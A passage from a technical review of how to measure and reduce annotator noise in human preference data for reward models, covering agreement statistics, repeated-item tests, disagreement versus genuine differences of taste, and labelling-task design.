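With three options and agreement of 0.717, an expert's estimated accuracy is 84%. As a check, the study used this accuracy to predict that all three experts would agree on 59.4% of pairs, and the true figure was 59.0%. This match is weaker support than it looks, because a mixture of obvious pairs and pairs on which experts choose at random between two of the options would predict 57.5%, which is also close. With only two options, the check would provide no support, because raw agreement alone would determine how often three annotators are unanimous.

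Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, derive an upper limit on annotator accuracy that doesn't require independent errors. Two annotators agree at least as often as they are both right. If each is right with probability p, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, then both are right at least p² of the time. Their accuracy p can therefore be no higher than √a, where a is their rate of agreement. For 73% agreement, the limit is about 85%. When accuracies differ, the limit applies to their average, but only approximately unless there are many annotators. The true accuracy could be far lower than the limit.

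### What score a reward model can reach

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it prefers the response that people preferred. If the test labels contain errors, even a perfect model will disagree with some of them. Suppose the model picks the better response with probability m and the annotator with probability p, and their errors are independent. The model's test score will be

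mp + (1 − m)(1 − p)

If annotators are right 84% of the time, a perfect model scores 84% against their labels. If they are right 75.5% of the time, a perfect model can't be expected to score above 75.5%. Label errors also make models look more alike than they are. With annotators who are right 84% of the time, a model that is also right 84% of the time scores 73%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 77%, so an improvement of six percentage points in accuracy raises the score by only about four.

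Lv and colleagues treat the experts' 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper limit for any model trained on their labels. Their best model scored 65.7%, so they conclude that most of its remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs rather than limits of the model. But the test labels were majority verdicts of at least three experts. If all pairs are equally hard, each expert is right about 83% of the time and a majority of three about 92%, which is also what a perfect model would score. The best model would then be right on about 69% of pairs, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. The limit would be 71.4% only in the opposite extreme, where experts guess on every pair that isn't obvious. The agreement rate alone doesn't determine where the limit lies between 71% and 92%.

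Models sometimes match human labels more often than people match each other. In *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models for generated music, people agreed on which piece was more musical 75.2% of the time, while one reward model matched the test labels 78% of the time. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people graded 168 images. Pairs of graders gave the same grade 57.6% of the time on average, and an automatic judge matched the majority grade 67.9% of the time. This would be expected if a majority label contains fewer errors than a single person's label.

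A developer can also overestimate the limit on a model's agreement with annotators by comparing each annotator with a majority that includes their own vote. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), ten professional graphic designers compared AI-generated posters, logos and other designs, with five designers assigned to each image. The paper's trained model matched the majority on 61.1% of pairs, compared with a "single-rater ceiling" of 74.1%. But each designer's own vote counts toward that majority, so even if all five chose at random, each would match it 69% of the time. The model's score isn't raised in this way because its choices don't count toward the majority.

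Comparing each designer with the majority of the others would be fairer. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) goes further by dividing each item's annotators into two groups. It estimates the limit from one group's labels and tests the model on the other's, so that random errors in the first group can't inflate both the limit and the model's score.

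### How reliability grows with more annotators

When a developer averages several people's ratings, the differences between items remain and independent errors partly cancel. If one annotator has reliability ρ, measured by the ICC, the average of k annotators has reliability

ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, named after two psychologists who published it independently in 1910. Broukhim and colleagues tested how many annotators preference data need. Each of their 100 prompts had two responses, and 94 people rated the responses on a slider from terrible to perfect, with about nine ratings per response. Half the group read the responses and half heard a synthetic voice read them. One person's ratings had an ICC of 0.312 for audio and 0.241 for text. The average of about nine had an ICC of 0.806 for audio and 0.738 for text. Applying the formula to the single-person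 figures gives the whole curve:

| Annotators | Reliability, audio | Reliability, text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The first few annotators improve reliability the most. Going from one to five more than doubles the reliability of the audio ratings, while going from nine to twenty adds only 0.10. The estimate that audio ratings need nine annotators to reach 0.80 is rough. The 95% confidence interval for the reliability of one audio annotator runs from 0.229 to 0.378, so the number needed could be from 7 to 14. The text ratings would need about 13, but the difference between audio and text could be due to chance.

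The formula assumes that new annotators will be as good as the existing ones. In a follow-up with 22 or 23 listeners in each group, people who also heard the earlier conversation in a single voice had an ICC of 0.032. Broukhim and colleagues traced this to some people who barely distinguished between responses. By the formula, reaching 0.80 would require hiring about 120 more people like them, but replacing the inattentive ones would be much cheaper.

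A reliable average rating doesn't guarantee a reliable preference. Broukhim and colleagues compared the response that readers rated highest on average with the one that listeners rated highest, and the two matched on only 53 of 100 prompts. Reading and listening may lead people to value different things. But the intraclass correlation (ICC) also rises when raters agree that all the responses to one prompt are better than all those to another. A preference label depends only on the difference between two responses to the same prompt, which may be much smaller and harder to measure.

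Reliability also limits how well a model's scores can correlate with people's. According to *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of word meanings and brain activity, a model that predicted every item's true value exactly would have a correlation of √ρ_k with the average of k people's ratings. For the audio ratings, this is 0.56 with one person's ratings and 0.90 with the average of nine. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) distinguishes this limit from the correlation between a typical person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. At the audio ratings' reliability, one person's ratings would have a correlation of about 0.49 with the average of eight others. So a model can match a typical annotator and still be far below the highest possible correlation.

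### Published figures for preference data

Older reports mostly give raw agreement. Broukhim and colleagues list 73% to 77% for the summaries that OpenAI used in 2020, 63% for Anthropic's 2022 data on helpful and harmless responses, and 60% for a 2024 study of generated music. These projects used different methods, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

Chance-corrected figures have since become more common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed two datasets of real requests to chatbots. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each response in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the difference between the ratings in each pair. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The researchers attributed most of the disagreement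 to differences of taste and unclear requests.

Other recent figures come from two papers. In *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (2025), people chose between descriptions of sounds. *TaP* (2025) generates preference data for text automatically, and people checked a sample of 300.

| Source | What people judged | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Chatbot responses, MultiPref | – | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
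| Zhang and colleagues | Chatbot responses, HelpSteer2 | – | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Chatbot responses | 59% (three options) | Weighted kappa 0.40 |
| Lv and colleagues | Research reports | 71.4% | Fleiss' kappa 0.428 |
| *TripScore* | Travel plans | 71.7% (three options) | Fleiss' kappa 0.504 |
| *TaP* | Text responses | Nearly 80% | – |
| *CMI-RewardBench* | Generated music | 75% | Alpha 0.50 |
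| *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* | Descriptions of sounds | – | Fleiss' kappa 0.41 to 0.45 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Graphic designs | – | Alpha about 0.19 |

All of these figures concern generated text, images or sound, so they are only indirect evidence about demonstrations by robots. Some samples are also small. The audio caption study measured agreement on 30 items per category.

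Quadratic weighted kappa is almost identical to an intraclass correlation (ICC) when both are computed on the same labels, so we can use the Spearman-Brown formula to roughly estimate the reliability of averaged labels. Averaging the four MultiPref verdicts gives a reliability of about 0.59. Averaging HelpSteer2 labels gives 0.66 with three annotators and 0.76 with five. Reaching 0.80 would take about 11 annotators per pair for MultiPref and 7 for HelpSteer2.

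### Why fixed thresholds mislead

Many papers interpret these numbers with Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, on which a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and one from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Landis and Koch said the divisions were arbitrary, and other scales divide the range differently. *CoTTAGE* (2026), which trains an automatic judge of generated audio, reports an ICC of about 0.70 for averaged ratings of sound quality. It describes this as moderate to good, citing two guides, one that classes 0.70 as "moderate" and one that classes it as "good".

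The same labels can also get different agreement ratings depending on the statistic. The four people who graded images in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* had an average weighted kappa of 0.531, which is "moderate", and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.350, which is only "fair". The difference is even bigger between the reliability of a single annotator and that of an average. In the study of German political rhetoric, the ICC for how far a text appealed to evidence was 0.14 for one person and 0.62 for the averaged ratings. Both are correct, but someone who plans to collect one label per item needs the single-person figure.

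Agreement also depends on which pairs people see. Lv and colleagues kept the two best reports for each question because a model would learn little from a good report paired with an obviously bad one. This probably lowered agreement while making the labels more useful. A developer could raise kappa by adding easy pairs. Kappa also varied by subject in the same study; it was 0.503 for law and regulation but 0.348 for the arts.

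Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that handle images and text, revised its instructions so that annotators looked for major errors and omissions. The share of answers on which all three annotators agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75%. This is an improvement if the developer cares mainly about major errors. If minor errors matter too, agreement may have risen only because annotators were checking for less.

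Removing disagreements after annotation is the least informative way to reach an agreement threshold. When Dsouza and Kovatchev dropped the comparisons with the widest disagreements, about 13% of the data, weighted kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.72. Weighted kappa falls as disagreements widen, so removing the widest ones was bound to raise it, though they take the increase as a sign that the remaining data are of high quality. The public version of HelpSteer2 also leaves out pairs with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues put them back before calculating their agreement score of 0.389.

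A better test is whether a dataset's labels are good enough for their purpose. A kappa of 0.43 between two people may be acceptable if five people vote on each training label, but it may be too low if only one person provides each label and the developer needs to detect small differences between policies. Some purposes may also require less agreement than the usual scales recommend. The designers in Zhu and colleagues' study had an alpha of only about 0.19, but they agreed significantly more than random raters would, and their preferences were consistent enough for a model to learn something from them.

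### High agreement on a wrong answer

The equation for accuracy has two solutions. Annotators who are right 84% of the time would be expected to agree 73% of the time, but so would annotators who are right 16% of the time. The formula uses the higher value because people are usually better than chance, but the labels alone cannot confirm that these annotators are.

Suppose every annotator picks the longer of two summaries 90% of the time, regardless of quality, and the longer one is better in exactly half the pairs. Any two annotators will agree 82% of the time. If the summaries appear in random order, kappa will be 0.64, which Landis and Koch classify as substantial, and the formula will put each annotator's accuracy at 90% when it is actually 50%. The ICC has the same weakness. If everyone rates long summaries higher, length counts as a real difference between items and raises the reliability.

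The limit that Xu, Walder and Xu derived doesn't help here, since an accuracy of 50% is well below it. Their method for showing that a model is more accurate than people would fail, because it assumes that when the human label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the mistake. A reward model that has learned from these annotators to prefer long summaries is more likely to repeat their mistakes than to give the right answer, and would match their labels very well.

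Language models used as annotators are likely to share errors. In *TaP*, different models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people. Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that models agreed with each other more than people did, and suggest that this may reflect a common bias and a lack of diversity. The higher agreement could come from models making fewer careless mistakes than people, or from similar training data giving them the same habits.

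To tell these apart, a developer needs evidence that doesn't come from the same annotators, such as the game scores that revealed crowd workers' errors in Atari or the benchmark tests that revealed students' errors in programming. If neither is available, the developer can at least vary only the length and check whether the annotators' judgments change.

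## Telling annotator error from real differences of preference

When Ana picks the longer of two summaries and Ben picks the shorter, an agreement statistic counts one disagreement, whether Ben likes short summaries or clicked the wrong button. Taking a majority vote over labels from more people would correct a wrong click, but it would also override Ben's preference if he chose deliberately.

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" instead of "disagreement" for plausible differences in labels, because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. Such differences arise when an item is ambiguous, when an annotator is unsure, when people want different things, or when several answers are correct. A developer who has only one label per item from each person can't distinguish any of these from a mistake.

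### Showing annotators the same pair twice

A simple test is to show annotators some of the pairs again later. If everyone shared one preference and made errors at random, annotators would disagree with their own earlier verdicts as often as they disagree with each other's.

In Anthropic's 2022 data, two different annotators disagreed on 37% of pairs. If annotators reversed their own verdicts on 20% of repeated pairs, random error would explain 20 percentage points of that disagreement but not the other 17.

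The annotators want different things on more than 17% of pairs, because a slip sometimes makes people with opposite preferences agree. Suppose each annotator has a settled preference on every pair and reports it with probability q. She contradicts herself when exactly one of her two verdicts is a slip, so

2q(1 − q) = 0.20

which gives a q of about 0.89. Two annotators who want the same thing will then disagree 20% of the time, and two who want opposite things will disagree 80% of the time. If they want opposite things on a share d of the pairs,

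0.20(1 − d) + 0.80d = 0.37

and d is about 0.28.

Some pairs are harder than others, and then no single q applies. But if the repeated verdicts are independent, the following always holds:

disagreement with each other − average disagreement with oneself = average of (p_Ana − p_Ben)²

where p is each person's probability of picking response A on a given pair. The gap is zero only if the two have the same probabilities on every pair.

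Two annotators' probabilities of choosing a given summary can also differ because one annotator is more careful. Suppose Ana picks the better summary 90% of the time and Ben always guesses. They disagree with each other on 50% of pairs. When shown the same pair twice, Ana contradicts herself 18% of the time and Ben contradicts himself 50% of the time, an average of 34%. Their disagreement with each other is 16 points higher than that average, even though Ben has no preferences. A developer should therefore check how often each person contradicts themselves before attributing such a gap to taste.

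Annotators may also remember their first verdict and repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. If they did so on 46% of the repeated pairs, their disagreement with themselves on the rest would be 0.20/0.54, or 37%, and the gap would disappear. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend putting at least 20 other items between the two showings, and using separate sessions if possible.

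They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, which is enough to catch someone who guesses but not to rank careful annotators. An annotator who reverses 4 verdicts out of 20 could have a true reversal rate from about 6% to 44%. Comparing self-disagreement with disagreement with others is more precise because it pools everyone's repeats.

A systematic review in *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers rarely report this test. In the paper's experiments on four language tasks, annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. The experts who compared long research reports disagreed on 28.6% of pairs. If they had been as inconsistent as Abercrombie's annotators, random error would explain nearly all of their disagreement, though the tasks were different.

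In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), five annotators each scored 60 images a second time. Their new scores had an average correlation of 0.79 with their own earlier ones, compared with 0.67 between different people. Dividing 0.67 by 0.79 gives 0.85, a rough estimate of how well different people's scores would correlate without random error. Most of the disagreement in this small group therefore seems to have been noise. The same test would work with videos of robot demonstrations.

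### Checking annotators without an answer key

Companies often check annotators by having an expert label some of the same pairs and counting the matches. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, argue that this works poorly for preference data because a careful annotator may legitimately have different preferences from the expert. They model an annotator as labeling some items carefully and the rest by coin flip, and propose using repeated items to estimate the share labeled carefully.

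Suppose Chloe is always careful but has different tastes from the expert on 30% of pairs. Dan has exactly the expert's tastes but flips a coin on 60% of pairs. Chloe matches the expert 70% of the time. Dan matches on the 40% he judges carefully and on half of the rest, which is also 70%, so their rates of agreement with the expert can't distinguish them. But if careful annotators always repeat their verdicts, Chloe will never contradict herself, while Dan will contradict himself on 42% of repeated pairs.

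A consistent annotator can still be wrong. Someone who always picks the longer response, for example, will pass the test perfectly.

Asking annotators for reasons can help find consistent mistakes. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 items by deciding whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They explained each label, and later judged whether their own and each other's labels made sense given the explanations. Annotators rejected their own labels on 37.6% of items and their peers' labels on 51.6%. After these checks, fewer items had more than one accepted label.

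The checks did not settle every case. Of 153 rejected "neutral" labels, 92 were rejected only by the peers. The person who gave such a label may have missed an error that the others saw, or may have had a defensible minority reading. Judging logical relations between sentences leaves less room for taste than judging chatbot responses, so errors may cause a smaller share of the disagreement in preference data than they do here.

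### What people disagree about in preference data

Zhang and colleagues measured how often annotators' preferences diverge in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They count a pair as diverging when annotators pick opposite winners and at least one has more than a slight preference. Preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

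They then read samples of the diverging pairs and listed ten causes. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other acts like one | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or a silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
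| Format | A numbered list or headings in a comparison of hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in writing | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to describe ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| The model's abilities | Attempting a garbled sum or saying it can't be done | 4% | 4% |
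| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | A wrong algorithm in an answer about number theory | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as length, technical level and unclear requests influence more than three-quarters of the disagreements, so they attribute most of them to taste rather than annotators' errors. People generally prefer longer responses, but the finding on length suggests that individuals differ in how much detail they want.

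But three of the researchers assigned the causes, and they often disagreed too. On 50 new examples from each dataset, their kappa, which counts only identical sets of causes as agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. With samples this small, each percentage in the table could also be off by roughly ten points.

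A bigger problem is that the list has no category for an annotator who guessed. Every cause it lists can be found in the request or the responses. If Ben clicked at random on the necklace question, the researchers would still see that one response had 356 words and the other had 53, and could attribute the disagreement to length. They coded only diverging pairs, so it is unclear how often the responses also differed in length or format when everyone agreed. If those differences were just as common in those pairs, they would explain little of the disagreement.

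The number of diverging pairs doesn't rule out random error either. Suppose four annotators share the same preference on every pair and each slips 11% of the time, as in the worked case. At least one will dissent on 38% of pairs, close to the 39% in MultiPref. This calculation ignores ties and the strength of preferences, so it doesn't show that the disagreement in MultiPref is noise. A developer needs repeated items to find out.

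Errors in the responses are also fairly common in the table, at 14% and 24%. In those cases, one annotator may have missed a mistake. Others may have noticed it but thought it mattered less than a clear explanation, which is closer to a difference of preference.

Evidence from a different method supports the view that some disagreement is stable. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides the variation in labels into parts due to items, annotators and combinations of the two. In its case study, some pairs of annotators consistently agreed and others consistently disagreed, which random errors would not produce. So Zhang and colleagues are probably right that taste matters a lot, but their coding doesn't establish that it causes most of the disagreement.

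### Reward models that predict a split

When an ordinary reward model gives responses A and B equal scores, it predicts an even split between them, whether all users are indifferent or half strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B.

Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models favored one response about as strongly when annotators' preferences diverged as when they agreed. Training on every individual label instead of the majority label didn't solve this. A system trained on these scores would learn to favor one group's preference as strongly as if everyone shared it.

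They therefore trained distributional reward models, which predict a range of scores for each response. In one version, response A has a mean score μ_A and a standard deviation σ_A, which represents how much people's opinions of it vary. The difference between the scores of A and B has

mean = μ_A − μ_B
variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ allows for people judging similar responses similarly. A difference smaller than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference.

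Suppose both responses have the same mean. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.4, the model predicts that 79% of people will call it a tie and almost nobody will have a strong preference. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts that 13% will call it a tie and 31% will strongly prefer each response.

Zhang and colleagues used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to test whether the models could spot strongly diverging pairs. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diverging pair a higher divergence score than a randomly chosen pair on which people agreed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

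| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy on preferences, MultiPref | Accuracy on preferences, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Distributional, mean and spread | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Distributional, predicts ratings from 1 to 5 | – | 0.648 | – | 65.9% |

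The reported improvement of 0.16 is the gap between the best distributional model on each dataset and the better of the two Bradley-Terry models. The Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than guessing, so the improvement over guessing is only 0.12 to 0.15. The model that predicts a mean and spread achieved this improvement without becoming less accurate at predicting which response people prefer.

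An AUROC of 0.648 is still too low for automatic filtering. Suppose 15% of pairs strongly diverge and a developer flags the 15% with the highest scores. If the scores of strongly diverging pairs and of all other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, only a little over a quarter of the flagged pairs will strongly diverge. The scores are more useful for choosing which pairs people should recheck.

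Language models used as judges have a similar problem. On MultiPref, one judge named a winner about as often in pairs where annotators' preferences diverged (73.8%) as in pairs where they agreed on a preference (73.1%). Zhang and colleagues also looked at unclear requests in WildBench, a benchmark that uses such a judge. In six examples, one model asked the user for clarification, and the judge preferred the other response in five of them.

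### Labels that express no settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that there is always a preference to model. They draw on survey research, which has found that people often answer questions they have no opinion about. In a 1964 study by Converse, people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their earlier answers. People also form judgements on the spot, depending on what the question brings to mind.

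On this basis they divide labels into four categories. The examples in the table come from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses on a scale of about 100 points. In each example, the same person rated the same response more than once.

| Category | Example | Ratings | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the annotator has no preference | An ordinary reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
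| Constructed preference: the annotator forms a judgement on the spot | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact: the annotator misreads the response or the task | A reply that merely repeats the prompt | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, though sometimes not yet firm | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | Train on it, allowing for different views |

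Four tests have been proposed for telling annotator error from real differences of preference. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the responses, or compare an annotator's verdicts on several items about the same value. None of these tests will catch annotators who consistently read the instructions differently from one another. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can be consistent while answering different questions. A developer would have to ask them how they understood the word.

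The evidence for the categories is weaker than the examples suggest. The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person's ratings of an identical prompt and response from the same model differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine preference. Because they examined only inconsistent ratings, a developer can't use these figures to estimate what share of all labels are non-attitudes.

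The researchers also classified the cases partly by subject. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could think of no plausible preference about them. And since PRISM's annotators rated responses within conversations, the same reply may sometimes have deserved a different rating in a different context.

Another problem with their broader estimate of inconsistency in PRISM (136 of 683 pairs, or 19.9%) is that only 65 of the 136 pairs involved identical responses. In most of the others, the annotator gave different scores to different responses to the same prompt, which is what a developer would want.

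The rewording test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. On three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Those two scores seem unlikely to reflect a stable judgement. But people rated the first request 15 points higher on average, so the researchers may have overlooked a real difference that many of the raters saw.

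### What filtering removes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that keeping only the more consistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms on whether the request was harmful.

This filter didn't use repeated items. For each annotator and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, the researchers calculated

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / variance expected in random sets of her ratings

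The measure penalises some people for distinguishing between requests. A person who rates all five privacy requests 80 scores zero, while one who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 scores much higher, even if the requests really range from harmless to serious and she would give the same ratings tomorrow.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a simulation described in an appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per request and took their majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the annotators, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 requests, while drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Any smaller group would probably change some verdicts, so a random half of the annotators would be a useful comparison.

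The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases verdicts towards leniency. But a filter that mostly removes lenient annotators also removes one side of a real disagreement about what is harmful. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models.

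This is the main worry of researchers who favour pluralism, the view that a system should reflect several legitimate preferences instead of a single consensus, and majority voting raises it too. Suppose a fifth of annotators consistently prefer short answers and the rest consistently prefer long ones. If a developer takes the majority vote of five randomly chosen annotators on each pair, the short answer will win on only about 6% of pairs. Xu and Jurgens (2026) add in *Beyond Consensus* that a majority can outvote the few annotators who are experts.

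Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, looked for such losses in Malaysia. One of their examples is the date of independence, which could be given as 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They had 20 people judge responses to 107 prompts on local topics, with three people per prompt marking each of three responses as acceptable or not. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority, so keeping only the most popular one would discard a response that most people accepted.

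That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. People can also accept two responses and still agree on which is better, and an ordinary reward model can give both a high score. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, because some participants defended the discarded responses on coherent local or practical grounds.

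The pluralist objection applies more to some filters than to others. Removing annotators who disagree with the majority excludes the consistent minority who like short answers, while removing those who reverse their verdicts on repeated pairs does not. The second filter can still unfairly exclude people who are nearly indifferent between two responses, since they will often reverse their verdicts on close pairs however carefully they read. A fairer filter would count reversals only on pairs with a large difference in quality.

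### Modelling annotators separately

If the differences are stable, a developer can predict each annotator's verdict instead of a single consensus. Xu and Jurgens describe two common designs. In one, all annotators share most of a neural network, but each has a separate final part that produces that person's label. In the other, the network represents each annotator by a list of numbers, called an embedding, and combines it with a representation of the item:

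P(label | item, annotator) = f(item, embedding of the annotator)

Embeddings suit large projects better because they can handle thousands of people who each labelled only a few items. Both designs let the model learn from the whole group while allowing individuals to differ. Xu and Jurgens describe a system that predicts individual votes and lets the developer choose whose votes to count, much like selecting a jury.

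Grouping annotators by age, gender or nationality may not capture the differences that matter. *Who and What?* (2026) attributes label variation largely to how individuals react to particular items, more than to annotators' characteristics or the items alone. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that political and racial attitudes correlate with judgements of toxic language, but also that adding demographic information to models may bring limited gains. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic traits explained almost none of the differences in their measure of inconsistency.

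Modeling an annotator separately is useful only if her preferences are stable. If she reverses half her verdicts when shown the same pairs again, a model trained on her labels will mostly fit noise.

### Choosing a remedy

A developer can start by repeating some pairs, well spaced, and comparing people's disagreement with themselves to their disagreement with others. It also helps to reword a few items and ask annotators for brief reasons. The remedy then depends on the results:

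1. If verdicts change with the wording, or annotators explain the criteria differently, write clearer instructions. Unclear requests need the missing context. If some annotators mark down a robot demonstration for using the opposite arm from the experts and others ignore it, the developer should tell them whether it matters.
2. If a few people often contradict themselves, even on pairs with an obvious answer, exclude their labels. Do not exclude people just for disagreeing with the majority.
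3. If nearly everyone contradicts themselves on close pairs, and about as often as they disagree with each other, collect more labels per pair. Drop items such as routine greetings, where there may be no preference to find.
4. If annotators are consistent but disagree with each other, show them each other's reasons. When someone withdraws a verdict because she missed an error, correct the label and send similar items to people with the knowledge or time to judge them.
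5. If they understand the instructions in the same way and still hold to opposite verdicts, model them separately. A developer who needs a single behaviour for everyone has to choose whose preference to follow, and more labels will only show how many people are on each side.

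## Designing the labelling task to reduce noise

Developers can prevent some bad labels instead of finding them afterwards. They have to decide what to put in the instructions, who may take part, how to phrase the question and how many people should answer it.

### Writing and piloting the instructions

Annotators mostly agree about obvious cases, so the instructions need to cover borderline ones. Annotators often disagreed in their first ratings for *HelpSteer2* (2024), NVIDIA's dataset of rated chatbot responses. NVIDIA and the company that managed the annotators then clarified edge cases, such as whether a response's coherence depends on earlier turns in the conversation and how to rate helpfulness when the request is unclear.

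*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the full guidelines for a larger NVIDIA dataset. The guidelines put overall helpfulness first, followed by correctness, clarity, length and difficulty of language. In one example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city of the final wrong. The other names England but gets the date and city right. Annotators should prefer the first response despite its extra mistake, because the user asked about the winner.

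Labelling rules make labels more consistent partly by replacing annotators' preferences with the developer's. One such rule is that annotators should slightly prefer the shorter response when two seem tied. This probably raises agreement on close pairs, but a reward model may then learn a preference for short answers that came from the guidelines.

A pilot can show whether annotators use the answer options as intended. For *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project that trains models to ask good research questions, annotators rated questions from 1 to 5 on effort, evidence and grounding. In the first quarter of the work, more than 85% of the ratings were 1 or 5. A five-point scale used this way records little more than a yes-or-no question would, and a smaller pilot might have revealed the problem sooner.

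### Screening and training annotators

NVIDIA's annotators took a training course and completed trial assignments, and only those who passed could join. For *UniSRM* (2026), a reward model for generated speech, applicants had to pass a short test of gold items, which have known answers.

A screening test can reject annotators who are good at finding errors if some of its "known" answers only reflect the researchers' tastes. Suppose a test has 20 pairs of responses, and applicants must match the researchers on at least 16. In ten pairs, one response contains a definite error. In the other ten, careful people prefer different responses. Ana spots every error but shares the researchers' taste only half the time, so she has a 38% chance of passing. Ben misses one error in ten but shares their taste nine times in ten, so he has a 96% chance. The researchers would usually hire Ben and reject Ana,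 although she is better at finding errors.

Selecting annotators who share the developer's own standard makes sense if that standard is the objective, as it was for Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. But this selection then partly explains why the annotators later agree with the researchers. A developer who wants to know what users prefer should test applicants only on pairs where one response is demonstrably wrong.

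### Scores or comparisons

Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence in their 720 pairs that comparing two responses is easier than scoring each one, as developers often assume. Students agreed with each other about equally often in both formats. But when the same student judged the same pair both ways, the two verdicts matched only 60% of the time. The sets of pairs that caused the widest disagreement in each format overlapped by only 25%.

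They conclude that the difficulty of labelling depends more on the question than on the pair, but random error could explain much of this. No student answered the same question twice, and students matched their own verdicts in the other format about as often as they matched another student's comparisons. With two annotators per pair, one careless answer can make a pair look difficult.

Comparisons can pick up differences that scores miss. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators scored both responses and then compared them. When two responses had the same average helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them 45.5% of the time.

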